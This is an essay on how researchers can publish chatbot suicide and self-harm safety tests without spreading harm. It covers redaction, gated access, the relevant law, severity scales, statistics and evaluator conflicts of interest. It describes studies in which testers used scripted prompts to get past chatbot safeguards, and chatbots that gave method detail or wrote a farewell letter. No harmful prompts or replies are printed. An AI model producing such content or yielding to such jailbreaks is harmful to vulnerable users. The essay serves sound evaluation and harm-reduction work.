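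Before ChatGPT existed, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language, faced a similar problem because their papers on hate speech and misinformation needed examples. In *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022) called the safe presentation of such text an unresolved issue and proposed four steps, partly inspired by journalism.

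Kirk and colleagues call the four steps preview, distance, disclaim and respect. Authors preview harmful text by putting a visible warning at least a page ahead of it. They distance themselves from it by using few examples and marking those with a watermark or gray type, or by replacing slurs and group names with placeholders. They disclaim a false statement by printing the correction and its source beside it. Respect means removing details that identify people and avoiding demeaning terms for the groups concerned. Authors record what they did under each heading in a checklist called HarmCheck. Kirk and colleagues also say it is safest to give no examples, but accept that some arguments require them.

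The advice works better for passages that encourage self-harm than for those that describe methods. A watermark can show that the author doesn't endorse an insult or a statement in favor of suicide, but readers can follow instructions just as easily in gray type. Replacing a slur with a placeholder can make a hateful sentence less harmful because the harm lies largely in the slur, but in a set of instructions the order of the steps may matter as much as the words. Disclaimers can even add to the harm, since correcting a chatbot's mistake about a method would teach readers the right version.

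To protect staff, Kirk and colleagues advise programmers to build their software with dummy text and bring in the real data only when they need it. This also helps with publication, because a tester who works this way has a safe version of the code to publish from the start. Kirk and colleagues also advise researchers to brief their team on the risks, limit how much each person reads, check in regularly and arrange psychological support.

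Practice has been uneven since 2022. Some papers have adopted the warning. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) put one before the introduction of their JMIR Mental Health paper because it contains excerpts from chatbot conversations. A warning lets readers decide whether to continue, but it doesn't change the excerpts. Two of the best-known tests made very different choices on the harder question of what to leave out.

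### A paper that withheld transcripts and printed prompts

Schoene and Canca wrote their prompts by hand, one script about suicide and one about self-harm. In both, the user said at the start that they wanted to harm themselves, never took it back, and later tried to get past the safeguards. They ran the scripts on six widely available products, all based on models that their developers have since replaced.

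Four of the six failed the self-harm test and two failed the suicide test. One chatbot's paid version failed both tests, while its free version failed neither. The paper's introduction reports that five of the six failed at least one test, but its results table shows four. Schoene and Canca acknowledge that they had no rigorous threshold for failure. By their description, one product in the "failed" column gave only general information, while others went much further.

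The paper opens with a content warning. Before publication, the researchers sent their results to OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Anthropic, which acknowledged them. In a disclosure note, the researchers cite AFSP's reporting guidelines and explain that they left out the specific prompts for the strongest attacks. They offer full transcripts to other researchers who have approval from an institutional review board (IRB), the American term for a research ethics committee.

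Yet the version dated September 10, 2025 prints two numbered sequences of questions, one of nine and one of 11. The results section refers to the questions by number, so a reader can see which question preceded each failure. It also describes the answers in enough detail to reveal information about methods, and a figure shows part of a conversation. The title imitates a request for harm, so a writer who follows the guidelines has to cite the paper by author and year.

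The disclosure note may still be accurate if the researchers withheld stronger prompts. But the printed questions produced the published results, and the companies were still working on the problem when the paper appeared. According to later news, the companies blocked the Northeastern researchers' prompts, but this reduces the danger only for those products and that wording.

Applying the four questions would have removed both sequences, the figure and most of the description of the answers. It would have kept the table of results and the paper's main finding, that chatbots disregarded an intention the user had already stated. The researchers also asked a practicing doctor to review the answers and reported the doctor's opinion. A developer needs to know it, but publishing it would lend the answers credibility, so the public version should give only a severity level.

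This paper understandably included more than it needed to, because a study built on two scripts has few numbers to report and has to rely on quoted text to make its argument. Running each script 50 times would have given the researchers a failure rate and much less reason to show the questions. They also hoped to publish the full version once the companies had fixed the failures. That makes sense for a jailbreak that no longer works on any product, but not for details of self-harm methods.

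### A release of 50,000 conversations

Transluce's evaluation included more than 50,000 simulated conversations and covered suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania. It tested 77 model variants, dated from May 2024 to July 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Transluce checked its simulated users and automated judges using human labels, automated diagnostics and anonymized data about real use.

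The newest models did much better than older ones. They almost never endorsed suicide, and they connected users with human support more often. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce deliberately made many of its simulated users difficult, so these rates are better for comparing models than for estimating how often real users encounter these failures.

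None of these results depends on quoting the transcripts, but Transluce released them with the judges' labels. Transluce describes a separate dataset on real users as privacy-preserving in its list of releases, but mentions no redaction of the simulated transcripts and no conditions on access. The announcement doesn't mention any protection for people who might open the transcripts.

Screening a collection of this size is hard. Reading 50,000 conversations at five minutes each would take one person about 4,200 hours, or two years of full-time work. If one conversation in 500 contained method detail, a filter that caught 95% of those 100 conversations would miss five. Even if reviewers read 3,000 conversations at random and found no method detail, the full set could still plausibly contain about 50 such conversations.

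A harmful reply is hard to find by chance among 50,000 conversations, which protects casual readers. But publishing the transcripts with labels that record which behavior each conversation contains lets anyone sort by label and go straight to the worst replies. Publishing the labels without the transcripts would prevent this and still let outsiders recalculate every rate.

Because Transluce published its transcripts openly, a skeptical developer, a student without funding or a charity without an ethics committee can examine the evidence without first persuading the evaluator. The transcripts are also less likely to surprise someone, since a person has to open the dataset and search it, while readers of Schoene and Canca's short paper come across the questions as they read. But someone deliberately looking for harmful output would get more from an open dataset, and the evaluator can't recall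 the copies.

A compromise would keep most of the benefit. The evaluator could publish all labels, grades and rubrics, add complete transcripts of conversations in which reviewers had found nothing harmful, and restrict access to the rest. Open tools would also help, because other researchers could use them to run new tests of current models instead of relying on the old transcripts. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that the organization planned to release its evaluation software by the end of 2026.

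### Making restricted access work

Restricted access means giving the full material only to people who meet stated conditions. The lightest form is a gate on a dataset's web page. *VEILED-SH*, a collection of 10,003 anonymized mental-health prompts set in Singapore, requires users to log in, share their contact details and accept conditions before they can open the files. The gate keeps out search engines and people who arrive by accident, and it leaves a record of who downloaded what, but it can't stop someone who gives a false name.

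Ethics approval is a stronger condition but fits the purpose badly. Ethics committees mainly protect people who take part in research, and a study of transcripts from simulated users has no participants. A committee might reasonably decline to review it, leaving a serious researcher unable to meet the condition. Journalists, regulators and many charities have no committee to ask. The disclosure note in Schoene and Canca's paper requires approval, but two later passages offer the scripts and responses on request alone.

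A better agreement would require the recipient to state a purpose, store the files securely, keep them away from other chatbots and public code, publish no method detail, and delete everything by an agreed date. The recipient should also specify who on their team will read the transcripts and what support those readers have. Someone who only wants to check how the tester graded the replies could read them on a supervised screen without taking a copy.

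Different people need different files. A developer gets the transcripts from its own product, a researcher studying crisis referrals may need only the parts of the replies that contain them, and someone studying how graders disagree could work from the graders' labels. Very few people need the details about self-harm methods.

Testers have an interest in refusing requests from their critics, so they shouldn't be the only ones who decide who gets the withheld material. A university data archive or a suicide-prevention charity could handle requests, apply written criteria and answer within, say, 30 days. An archive also lasts longer than a researcher's email address. If the tester reports how many requests came in and how many succeeded, readers can judge whether the offer of access is real.

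Material from real people needs more protection than simulated chats. ELLIS Alicante's *Mental Health Crisis Benchmark and Response Evaluation Datasets* include 2,252 examples selected from publicly available conversations about mental health. Although these conversations are already public, someone who once asked strangers for help didn't agree to appear in a test of chatbots, and a search for their exact words may lead back to the original post. Publishing a paraphrase or a new example written by a clinician avoids this risk.

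### What the law prohibits

Printing or sharing a harmful output can also raise legal questions. In Australia and the United Kingdom, the main offenses depend on what a person intends. New Zealand restricts what people may publish about real deaths.

Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Suicide Related Material Offences) Act 2005* created two federal offenses, which took effect on January 6, 2006. The first is using the internet or a phone service to access, send or publish material that incites suicide, or that promotes or gives instruction on a particular method, intending that somebody use it for such a purpose. The second is possessing, producing or supplying such material, intending to use it in the first offense. Each carries a fine of up to 1,000 penalty units, a standard unit whose value the government adjusts over time. The official register lists the 2005 Act as in force, and *Using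 a Carriage Service For Suicide-Related Material*, a guide by the law firm Armstrong Legal, presents the first offense as current law.

A tester who gets method instructions from a chatbot has caused such material to be transmitted, so the test is legal only if the tester lacks the prohibited intent. The Act has no exemption for research, and it protects public discussion of suicide only for people without that intent. A dated protocol written before the first prompt is good evidence of the tester's intent. Redaction also helps, because removing the instructions makes it harder to argue that the tester wanted to provide them. The 2005 text applies to suicide and doesn't mention self-harm without the wish to die.

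In England and Wales, the Suicide Act 1961 makes it an offense to intentionally encourage or assist suicide. In 2021, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended a similar offense for serious self-harm. That offense is now in section 184 of the Online Safety Act 2023, with a maximum sentence of five years (Police Oracle, *Those who encourage serious self-harm could be jailed for five years*). The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will repeal and replace section 184, but the repeal had not come into force as of late August 2026.

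Section 136 of the new Act has no research exemption, but internet companies don't commit the offense merely by providing the service that carries a message. This could protect a website that hosts a tester's dataset, but not the tester who uploads it. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records an amendment, moved in March, that called for official guidance on the offense, including its requirement of specific intent. The government would have to consult self-harm charities, mental health professionals and lawyers before issuing the guidance, which would help testers as much as charities.

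According to the New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Coroners Court*, for deaths on or after July 22, 2016, people may not make public the method or suspected method of a suicide, or any detail that suggests it, such as the place. Before the coroner's finding, they may call a death a "suspected suicide" but not a suicide. *Safely reporting about suicide*, a guide for media and digital creators, explains that the chief coroner can grant exemptions. Researchers would also have to request one.

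These restrictions were once broader. Beck (2026), a law thesis at Auckland University of Technology, traces them back to 1951 and examines whether research on suicide contagion justifies what remains after the 2016 amendment. The ban doesn't apply to a test with an invented persona, because no one has died. It could apply if the report also discusses a real person's death or prints that person's chat log, which may reveal the method. Under New Zealand's *Coroners Act 2006*, a coroner can also prohibit publication of evidence from an inquiry, which may include a chat log.

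A well-meaning researcher could probably print a lot of harmful output without breaking the Australian or British laws, because those laws target people who want others to come to harm. Legal advice is still worth getting before publishing internationally, but a passage that is lawful to print can still be unsafe for someone at risk to read.

### One finding, from raw record to print

Suppose that a tester runs one persona 40 times on a widely used chatbot, without a jailbreak. In six conversations, the chatbot expresses concern and names a crisis line, then compares methods and adapts the comparison to the persona. The tester has reported the failure, and the developer's deadline has passed. With placeholders for all the sensitive content, the record and its public version look like this:

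| Part of the record | Raw record | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | [NAME], [AGE], [TOWN], [RECENT LOSS] | [AGE BAND], [LEVEL OF RISK] |
| Prompts | [OPENING MESSAGE], [DISCLOSURE OF RISK], [LAST MESSAGE BEFORE FAILURE] | [NUMBER OF MESSAGES], [OPEN DISCLOSURE] |
| Reply | [CONCERN], [CRISIS LINE], [COMPARISON], [ADAPTATION TO PERSONA] | [CONCERN], [CRISIS LINE], [METHOD DETAIL REMOVED] |
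| Screenshot | [FULL REPLY] | [SETTINGS PAGE SHOWING VERSION AND DATE] |
| Grader's notes | [SEVERITY LEVEL], [OPINION ON ACCURACY] | [SEVERITY LEVEL] |
| Dataset row | [CONVERSATION ID], [LABELS], [TRANSCRIPT] | [CONVERSATION ID], [LABELS] |

The tester's first draft quotes one reply and blanks out the names and numbers. This fails because readers can still see how many options the reply compared and in what order. The draft also keeps the persona's town and recent loss, which make it easier for readers in similar circumstances to identify with the persona.

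The next draft overcorrects. It states only that [PRODUCT] "responded inappropriately to a vulnerable user". The developer could answer that the tester disliked the chatbot's tone, and a parent couldn't tell whether the problem was serious. The final version is short but specific:

> On [DATE], [PRODUCT, VERSION] gave harmful output in 6 of 40 conversations with a simulated adult who had openly disclosed suicidal thoughts. The test used no jailbreak. All six replies expressed concern and named a crisis line, but also contained [METHOD DETAIL REMOVED], which graders rated [SEVERITY LEVEL]. The developer received the full record on [EARLIER DATE]. Qualified researchers can apply to [ARCHIVE] for access.

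The public text omits that the chatbot compared methods and adapted the comparison. Those facts make the failure worse, and the developer needs them to fix it, but printing them would show people looking for such help what the product can do. Readers can still see how serious the failure was from the severity level.

The tester keeps the raw record unchanged and sends a copy to [ARCHIVE] under the [CONVERSATION ID] used in the public dataset. Someone with access can then find the six replies behind the printed sentence and decide whether the label was fair.

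## Keeping a redacted finding open to checking

Few readers will ever apply to an archive for six transcripts. The rest have to take the tester's word that the deleted text was labeled correctly, and critics of redaction can object that this makes it easy to mislabel replies on purpose. An evaluator who wants headlines or donations can exaggerate the danger of a clumsy reply, while a developer facing lawsuits can play down a reply that is dangerous. If the two disagree, someone who has only the published report can't tell who is right.

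This is a strong objection, but quotations prove less than it implies. A quoted reply shows at most that a chatbot wrote something once, not how often it does so or how many harmless replies the tester passed over to find it. The reply may also be fake, since anyone can edit a web page's text in their browser before taking a screenshot. OpenAI and Common Sense Media disagreed about the missing parental alerts largely because of when the testers had linked the accounts, which no quoted reply could settle.

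Quoting a reply helps when the developer and the tester disagree about what it meant. If the developer thinks the reply expressed sympathy and the tester thinks it endorsed the user's plan, readers of a redacted report can't judge for themselves, so someone independent has to read the reply for them. Most other doubts about a finding concern facts that the tester can safely publish.

### What to publish instead of the reply

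ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's AI safety institute, asks evaluators to report at least the purpose of a test, its method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends "selective disclosure", which means giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, where evaluators also can't publish everything they asked the model.

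For a self-harm test, these details answer most of the doubts that a quotation seems to answer:

| Detail to publish | What readers can check with it |
|---|---|
| Model version and test date | Whether people still use the model that failed |
| App or programming interface (API) | Whether ordinary users would have had the same safeguards |
| Settings, account age and any instructions given before the first message | Whether the tester made a failure more likely |
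| Number of user messages before the failure | Whether it happens at once or only in long conversations |
| Number of prompts, and of runs for each | Whether the failure depends on one wording |
| Grading rules, and who applied them | Whether a mild fault could count as a failure |
| Agreement between graders | How much the result depends on who graded it |
| Failure rate at each severity level | Whether the total consists of a few grave replies or many poor ones |

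Publishing the conversations that graders passed as harmless also lets a skeptic who thinks the graders were too strict see what they let through.

### Thirty questions, asked 100 times each

In a 2025 Psychiatric Services paper, Ryan McBain of the research organization RAND and ten colleagues showed how much a study can report in numbers. Thirteen psychiatrists and clinical psychologists rated 30 hypothetical questions related to suicide by the risk that someone would use an answer to enable suicide. The scale ran from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), according to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025). The researchers averaged the ratings, sorted the questions into five risk levels, and put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times.

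That produced 9,000 replies. Two researchers coded each one as direct if it answered the question with specific information, and as nondirect if it deflected, generalized or refused (Petrova, 2025, *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*).

All three chatbots declined every very-high-risk question every time, as the clinicians would have wanted. ChatGPT and Claude also answered every very-low-risk question directly, while Gemini did so in 25% of its replies. Responses to low-, medium- and high-risk questions were erratic. ChatGPT answered 73% of low-risk questions directly and 78% of high-risk ones. Claude directly answered 69% of the high-risk questions and Gemini 20%.

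In *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) call this the most methodologically robust evidence on the subject. They report that Claude's odds of answering directly were about twice ChatGPT's (odds ratio 2.01, 95% confidence interval 1.71 to 2.37), while Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's (0.09, 0.08 to 0.11). Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of percentages. If ChatGPT answered a question directly 70% of the time, these ratios would put Claude at about 82% and Gemini at about 17%.

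The review also reports that the odds of a direct answer at low, medium and high risk did not differ significantly from those at very low risk, even though ChatGPT's rate fell from 100% to 78%. The likely reason is that the 9,000 replies came from only 30 questions, an average of six per level. With six questions in a level, a chatbot that always refuses one instead of always answering it lowers that level's rate by 17 points.

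Readers can check much of the study without seeing the replies. For example, Psychiatric News wrote that the researchers asked each question a thousand times, but with 30 questions and three chatbots, that would make 90,000 replies. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reports that the tests took place in October 2024 and used GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all through cloud services for businesses. The "ChatGPT" in the results was therefore a small model on Microsoft's Azure, and the figures may not hold for the app most people use. The study also asked each question on its own, without any surrounding conversation.

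A direct answer isn't necessarily dangerous, and for a low-risk question it is usually what the user needs. The clinicians rated the questions, not the replies, so the finding that 78% of replies to high-risk questions were direct answers doesn't measure how much harm those replies could do. According to Petrova, the coders recorded suggestions of help only in nondirect replies, so the figure doesn't show how many direct answers also named a crisis line. An average can also hide the worst cases. McBain told the Harvard Gazette, in *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?*, that ChatGPT had answered one high-risk question all 100 times.

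Some findings need no redaction. For example, when ChatGPT referred users to a hotline, it consistently gave an outdated number instead of 988. Publishing this endangers nobody, and anyone can verify it.

### When the question is the hazard

Several of the 30 questions name a method, and news stories about the study printed some of them. Even without the chatbot's reply, a reader can learn of a new method from a question, infer that it works, or get the idea of comparing it with others. A tester who redacts every reply but prints the questions therefore still publishes some of the method detail.

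The public version can instead list each question's identifier, risk rating, broad type (such as statistics, requests for support or requests for method detail) and result for each chatbot. This is more useful than a few sample questions because readers can see whether one question accounts for most of the failures. If readers need an example, the tester can print one of the very-low-risk questions, which ask for information such as public statistics.

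Testers also have a scientific reason to withhold questions. ISED warns that published test questions may end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well on the test without being safer in general. It suggests keeping a large part of any test set private. Testers who withhold the dangerous questions can therefore reuse them on later models and still get meaningful results.

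### A severity scale without examples

Labels such as "high risk" are easy to confuse. One question that 404 Media describes as high-risk closely resembles one that Psychiatric News lists as very high risk. The distinction matters because ChatGPT answered 78% of the high-risk questions and none of the very-high-risk ones. A scale for grading replies works better with numbered levels and a definition of each.

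The following scale has five levels. The last column gives invented results from 200 runs, in which a run is one complete conversation.

| Level | Definition | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recognizes the risk, points the person to help and contains nothing harmful | 140 |
| 1 | Contains nothing harmful, but misses the risk or offers no route to help | 33 |
| 2 | Treats suicide or self-harm as acceptable, or helps the person prepare for it or hide it, without method detail | 15 |
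| 3 | Urges the person to act, or gives method detail in general terms | 9 |
| 4 | Gives method detail that the person could act on without looking further | 3 |

Graders score a run by its worst content, so a crisis line at the end doesn't lower the score. They consider all the replies in a run together, because a chatbot may spread across several messages what it wouldn't put in one. They don't check whether method details are accurate, because nobody should have to do that research and inaccurate details can also injure someone.

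The tester should decide before the first run which levels count as dangerous. Here, levels 3 and 4 do, for a total of 12 runs. Someone who chooses the cutoff afterwards can report 27 harmful runs to a newspaper or three to a developer, and both figures would be accurate. Publishing the count for each of the five levels prevents this. In a comparison of several products, merging levels 2 to 4 in the public table is safer, so that the table doesn't show which chatbot gives the most usable answers.

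Without examples, a grading scale is vaguer, and graders will disagree about borderline cases. They can work from a private version with examples, but readers then need to know how well it worked. The simplest measure, the percentage of runs on which two graders agree, is misleading when failures are rare. Suppose two graders each mark 12 of 200 runs as dangerous, but only seven of these are the same runs. They agree on those seven and on the 183 that neither marked, which is 95% of the runs. Two people who each marked 12 runs at random would agree on about 89%.

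Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible. Here it is (0.95 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The raw counts may be even more informative. Both graders considered 3.5% of the runs dangerous, and at least one considered 8.5% dangerous, so a developer and a tester could still disagree about where the rate falls in that range.

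Automated judges need a further check, because they can rank replies correctly and still be too lenient. An earlier study by McBain's team, *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, had three models rate 48 possible responses to suicidal people and compared the ratings with those of expert suicidologists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with the experts', but it rated 39 of the 48 responses as more appropriate than the experts did. ChatGPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.93, and it rated 40 responses higher. These models are old, but a high correlation still doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient. Testers who use an automated judge should report how often it missed failures that clinicians had found and how often it flagged replies they had passed.

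### How much 200 runs can show

Twelve dangerous runs in 200 is a rate of 6%, but another 200 runs would probably give a different number. A 95% confidence interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from the observed one. ISED recommends them for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has an interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right isn't clearly better.

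The usual textbook formula works badly for rare events. For 12 in 200 it gives 2.7% to 9.3%, which is tolerable, but for 0 in 200 it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the tester had proved the chatbot safe. The Wilson interval avoids this. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of runs and *z* as 1.96 for a 95% interval, it is:

center = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* / (1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)

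For *p* = 0.06 and *n* = 200, the center is 0.068 and the half-width is 0.034, so the interval is about 3.5% to 10.2%. For the three runs at level 4 alone, it is 0.5% to 4.3%. The tester can fairly claim that the chatbot gives dangerous replies more than 3% of the time in this test, but "one in 16 conversations" is too precise.

Even a test with no failures in 200 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.5%, because at that rate the chance of seeing none is just under 5% (0.985²⁰⁰). The Wilson interval has a slightly higher upper limit of 1.9%. With 10,000 such conversations a week, a 1.5% rate would mean about 150 failures.

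These intervals assume that each run is an independent sample of what the tester wants to measure, but repeats of the same prompt aren't a sample of different users. Suppose that the 200 runs were ten prompts with 20 runs each, and that all 12 failures came from one prompt. That prompt then fails 60% of the time, and the other nine may never fail. For estimating how the chatbot would handle new prompts, the sample is ten prompts, one of which failed, and the Wilson interval is roughly 2% to 40%. McBain's 100 repeats measured very precisely how each chatbot handled those 30 questions, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would handle others.

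Someone with a fixed budget should therefore usually add prompts before repeats. Ten repeats of 20 prompts reveal more about a chatbot than 100 repeats of two. Repeats are most useful for showing a developer that a particular failure is real. Publishing each prompt's results under an identifier lets readers recalculate the interval, whether the budget went to prompts or repeats.

### Letting someone else read the record

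No statistic can show that a run marked level 4 deserved that rating. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that transparency isn't enough when some details are rightly confidential, so outsiders should verify what AI companies claim about safety. The argument applies equally to those companies' critics, whose claims outsiders should also verify.

The best check is for a clinician or a second laboratory to regrade the full record without seeing the original grades or the product's name. A reader who receives only the 12 runs graded dangerous can catch exaggeration, but not failures that the tester missed. Even if a random 40 of the other 188 runs were added and all 40 proved harmless, about a dozen dangerous runs could remain among the rest, as many as the tester reported. A second reader can get through all 200 runs in about 17 hours, at five minutes a run,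 so only much larger tests need sampling.

The report should give the second reader's result in numbers, for example, "An outside psychiatrist regraded all 200 runs and marked 10 as dangerous, including nine of our 12." It should also identify who chose and paid the psychiatrist, and include both sets of grades if they differ. The AI Evaluator Forum letter on embedded evaluators similarly asks companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company employees.

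The second laboratory can also run the prompts itself. This is a stronger test because it doesn't depend on the first tester's record, but it requires the same version of the model. If the developer has changed the model since, a rerun that produces no harmful responses doesn't show that the original finding was wrong.

Unlike a clinician or a laboratory, a regulator may have the power to ask the developer for its logs of the tester's accounts. These would show whether the conversations took place as described or were fabricated. But a regulator may have no clinicians on staff and no duty to respond, so sending it the record doesn't mean that anyone has checked it. The report should state only that the regulator received the file, unless the regulator has confirmed more. In some countries, the public can request documents that an agency holds, so before sending any method detail, the tester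 should ask how the regulator would protect it.

A developer can check its logs without waiting for a regulator. A tester who has given the developer the account names and times of every run can publicly ask whether the logs match the finding. If the developer has the logs but disputes only the tester's "methodology", it has passed up an easy way to prove its case.

### A fingerprint for the sealed record

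Outside readers may not see the transcripts until months later, after a dispute has started. By then, the developer may suspect that the tester has edited them. The tester can rule this out by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the transcripts at the start.

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 64-character fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its fingerprint or to make a second file that matches. The tester puts the whole record into one file, computes its fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint somewhere with a reliable date, ideally before contacting the developer. An outside reader who later receives the file can recompute the fingerprint, and a match shows that the record hasn't changed since that date.

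The tester should add a salt, a long, secret random string included with the file when calculating the fingerprint. Without one, people can work out short or predictable text by guessing. If a tester publishes a sentence with one word removed, along with a fingerprint of the complete sentence, anyone can use a computer to try a thousand likely words in well under a second and see which one matches. With a salt of 32 random bytes, there are too many combinations to try. The outside reader needs both the salt and the file to check the fingerprint, so the tester has to store both safely.

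If the tester fingerprints each run separately, with a different salt each time, the second reader can verify one disputed conversation without receiving the other 199. The files must also stay unchanged. Resaving a transcript in a word processor may alter it invisibly, and an honest tester would then fail the check.

A fingerprint doesn't show that the record was true to begin with. Someone could invent 200 conversations and fingerprint them, or run 2,000 and fingerprint only the worst 200. Publishing the test plan in advance, with the number of prompts and runs, makes such selective reporting harder. Exposing invented conversations requires the developer's logs or a successful rerun.

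### Who had influence over the evaluator

When readers can't see the evidence, it matters more who graded it and what the graders had to gain. AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), the disclosure standard Transluce followed, covers this. The AI Evaluator Forum published it on December 4, 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so it helped set the standard it reports under.

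The document ends with a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish. Two of its conditions are that the company under test had no organizational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest, including shares in the company or its competitors. Readers can then compare answers to the same items across reports, which most papers on chatbots and suicide don't allow.

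Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's checklist asks only whether staff "simultaneously" work for the company or a direct competitor, so it misses people who have just left, recently finished consulting or are discussing a job. The journal PNAS asks its authors about the previous 48 months. One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Transluce's mental health report. One of its coauthors had earlier consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the safety document for GPT-4o, one of the models tested. GPT-4o did badly in the test, so there is no sign that this tie softened the results, but readers should be able to weigh it themselves.

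Redaction raises the concern that an evaluator has exaggerated a finding, as well as the more common concern that it has gone easy on the company. Exaggeration is most likely when a rival of the company funds the evaluator. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1's rule on control covers only the company under test. A competitor's shareholding must be disclosed, but AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator. He cites Goodfire, which OpenAI chose as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before, although nothing public indicates that Anthropic controls it.

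Other interests can also lead evaluators to exaggerate self-harm test results. An evaluator may be selling a "safe" chatbot, acting as a paid expert for a family that is suing the developer, or using the findings to raise money. These interests don't make a result wrong, but a tester can disclose them by adding a few lines to the AEF-1 checklist about work for any developer in the past four years, job discussions, close relatives' interests, rival products and lawsuits. The medical journal editors' conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman uses as a comparison, is about a page long, so this needn't take much space.

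### Comparing results as models change

Even a finding that everyone accepts goes out of date. McBain's team ran its test in October 2024 and published in August 2025. Kelly and colleagues finished searching for studies in December 2025 and submitted their review in June 2026, 20 months after the test. They acknowledge that the "rapid versioning" of AI models limits their findings. Of the 29 papers they reviewed, 15 were still preprints, perhaps because journals publish papers more slowly than developers release models.

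This makes some of the review's comparisons hard to interpret. Kelly and colleagues found that leading proprietary chatbots responded better than open-source models and many AI companions, but a newer proprietary model may have been compared with an older open one. The studies also measured different things. A study that counts direct answers and one that counts responses without a crisis line can give the same chatbot very different scores, so averaging their percentages would be meaningless.

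Patterns that recur across several models deserve more confidence than any single rate. For example, Kelly and colleagues found in their review that models had trouble with moderate or ambiguous risk, and Elbarbary and colleagues found a similar weakness in four studies that compared chatbots with clinical judgment. The two reviews probably share some studies, so they don't independently confirm each other, but the weakness appeared in several generations of models and under different test designs.

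The best way to compare an old and a new version of a product is to run the same private prompts on both in the same week. If the old version gives 12 dangerous runs in 200 and the new one gives 5, the rate has fallen from 6% to 2.5%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a rise of about 0.6 percentage points to a fall of about 7.9, so chance could still explain the result, and the developer would need to run more prompts before announcing a cut of more than half.

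Grading can also drift. Clinicians may become stricter after a widely reported death, and an automated judge may change when its developer updates it. To detect this, the tester can mix some of last year's transcripts into this year's batch and have the graders score them all without knowing which are old. If the old transcripts get worse grades than they did last year, part of any apparent decline in the chatbot is due to stricter grading. This check works only if someone has kept the full transcripts, including the replies that nobody should publish.

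## Press releases, headlines, warnings and helplines

A tester can control what goes to graders, archives and regulators, but not what a newsroom prints. A reporter can still publish a detail that the tester removed from a paper, by asking for the worst example and getting it, repeating the test, or finding a similar passage in a lawsuit.

Reporters have good reasons for all of this. An example makes a failure easy to grasp, a rerun shows whether it still happens, and a newspaper can cite a court filing. If the tester simply refuses to help, the reporter will look elsewhere, so the tester needs to offer a safer alternative that serves the same purpose.

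### Three tests in the news

When Ryan McBain's study of 30 suicide-related questions appeared in August 2025, its tests were ten months old and the chatbots had changed. A Live Science reporter tried some of the riskier questions on newer versions for *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide*. Gemini answered questions that the earlier version had avoided. Both Gemini and ChatGPT answered at least one question from the very-high-risk group, which no chatbot in the study had done.

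The story opens with a helpline number and prints none of the questions or replies. But readers still learn something about how to get such replies, because the reporter explains how the conversation reached that point, compares how specific two products are, and mentions what search engines offer. The headline begins with McBain's description of the replies as "extremely alarming" and refers to details about methods. Researchers who withhold examples but describe them in such strong terms should expect the description to appear in the headline.

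The rerun tested products people were using at the time, which is rare in journals. Google defended its safeguards without directly addressing the worst reply, OpenAI pointed to a blog post, and Anthropic didn't respond. But the story doesn't include the number of attempts the reporter made, so readers can't tell whether a reply was rare or common. McBain told Live Science that he wanted a benchmark that third parties could run independently. A tester with the same aim can rerun the withheld questions when a newsroom asks and share the counts.

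*Fake Friend* (2025) is a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation. Its researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, one of them a lonely girl with suicidal thoughts, and entered 20 prompts for each. They also sent each of the 60 prompts through the API 20 times and judged 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) harmful.

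The report begins responsibly, with a list of distressing themes and a page of American and British helplines. Two pages later, it prints a complete farewell letter that ChatGPT wrote. It then gives the girl's profile and passages from her chats, and an appendix contains the prompts. The organization's web post, *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), leaves out the letter but lists harmful replies by the number of minutes each took to obtain. The post has a content warning but no helpline number.

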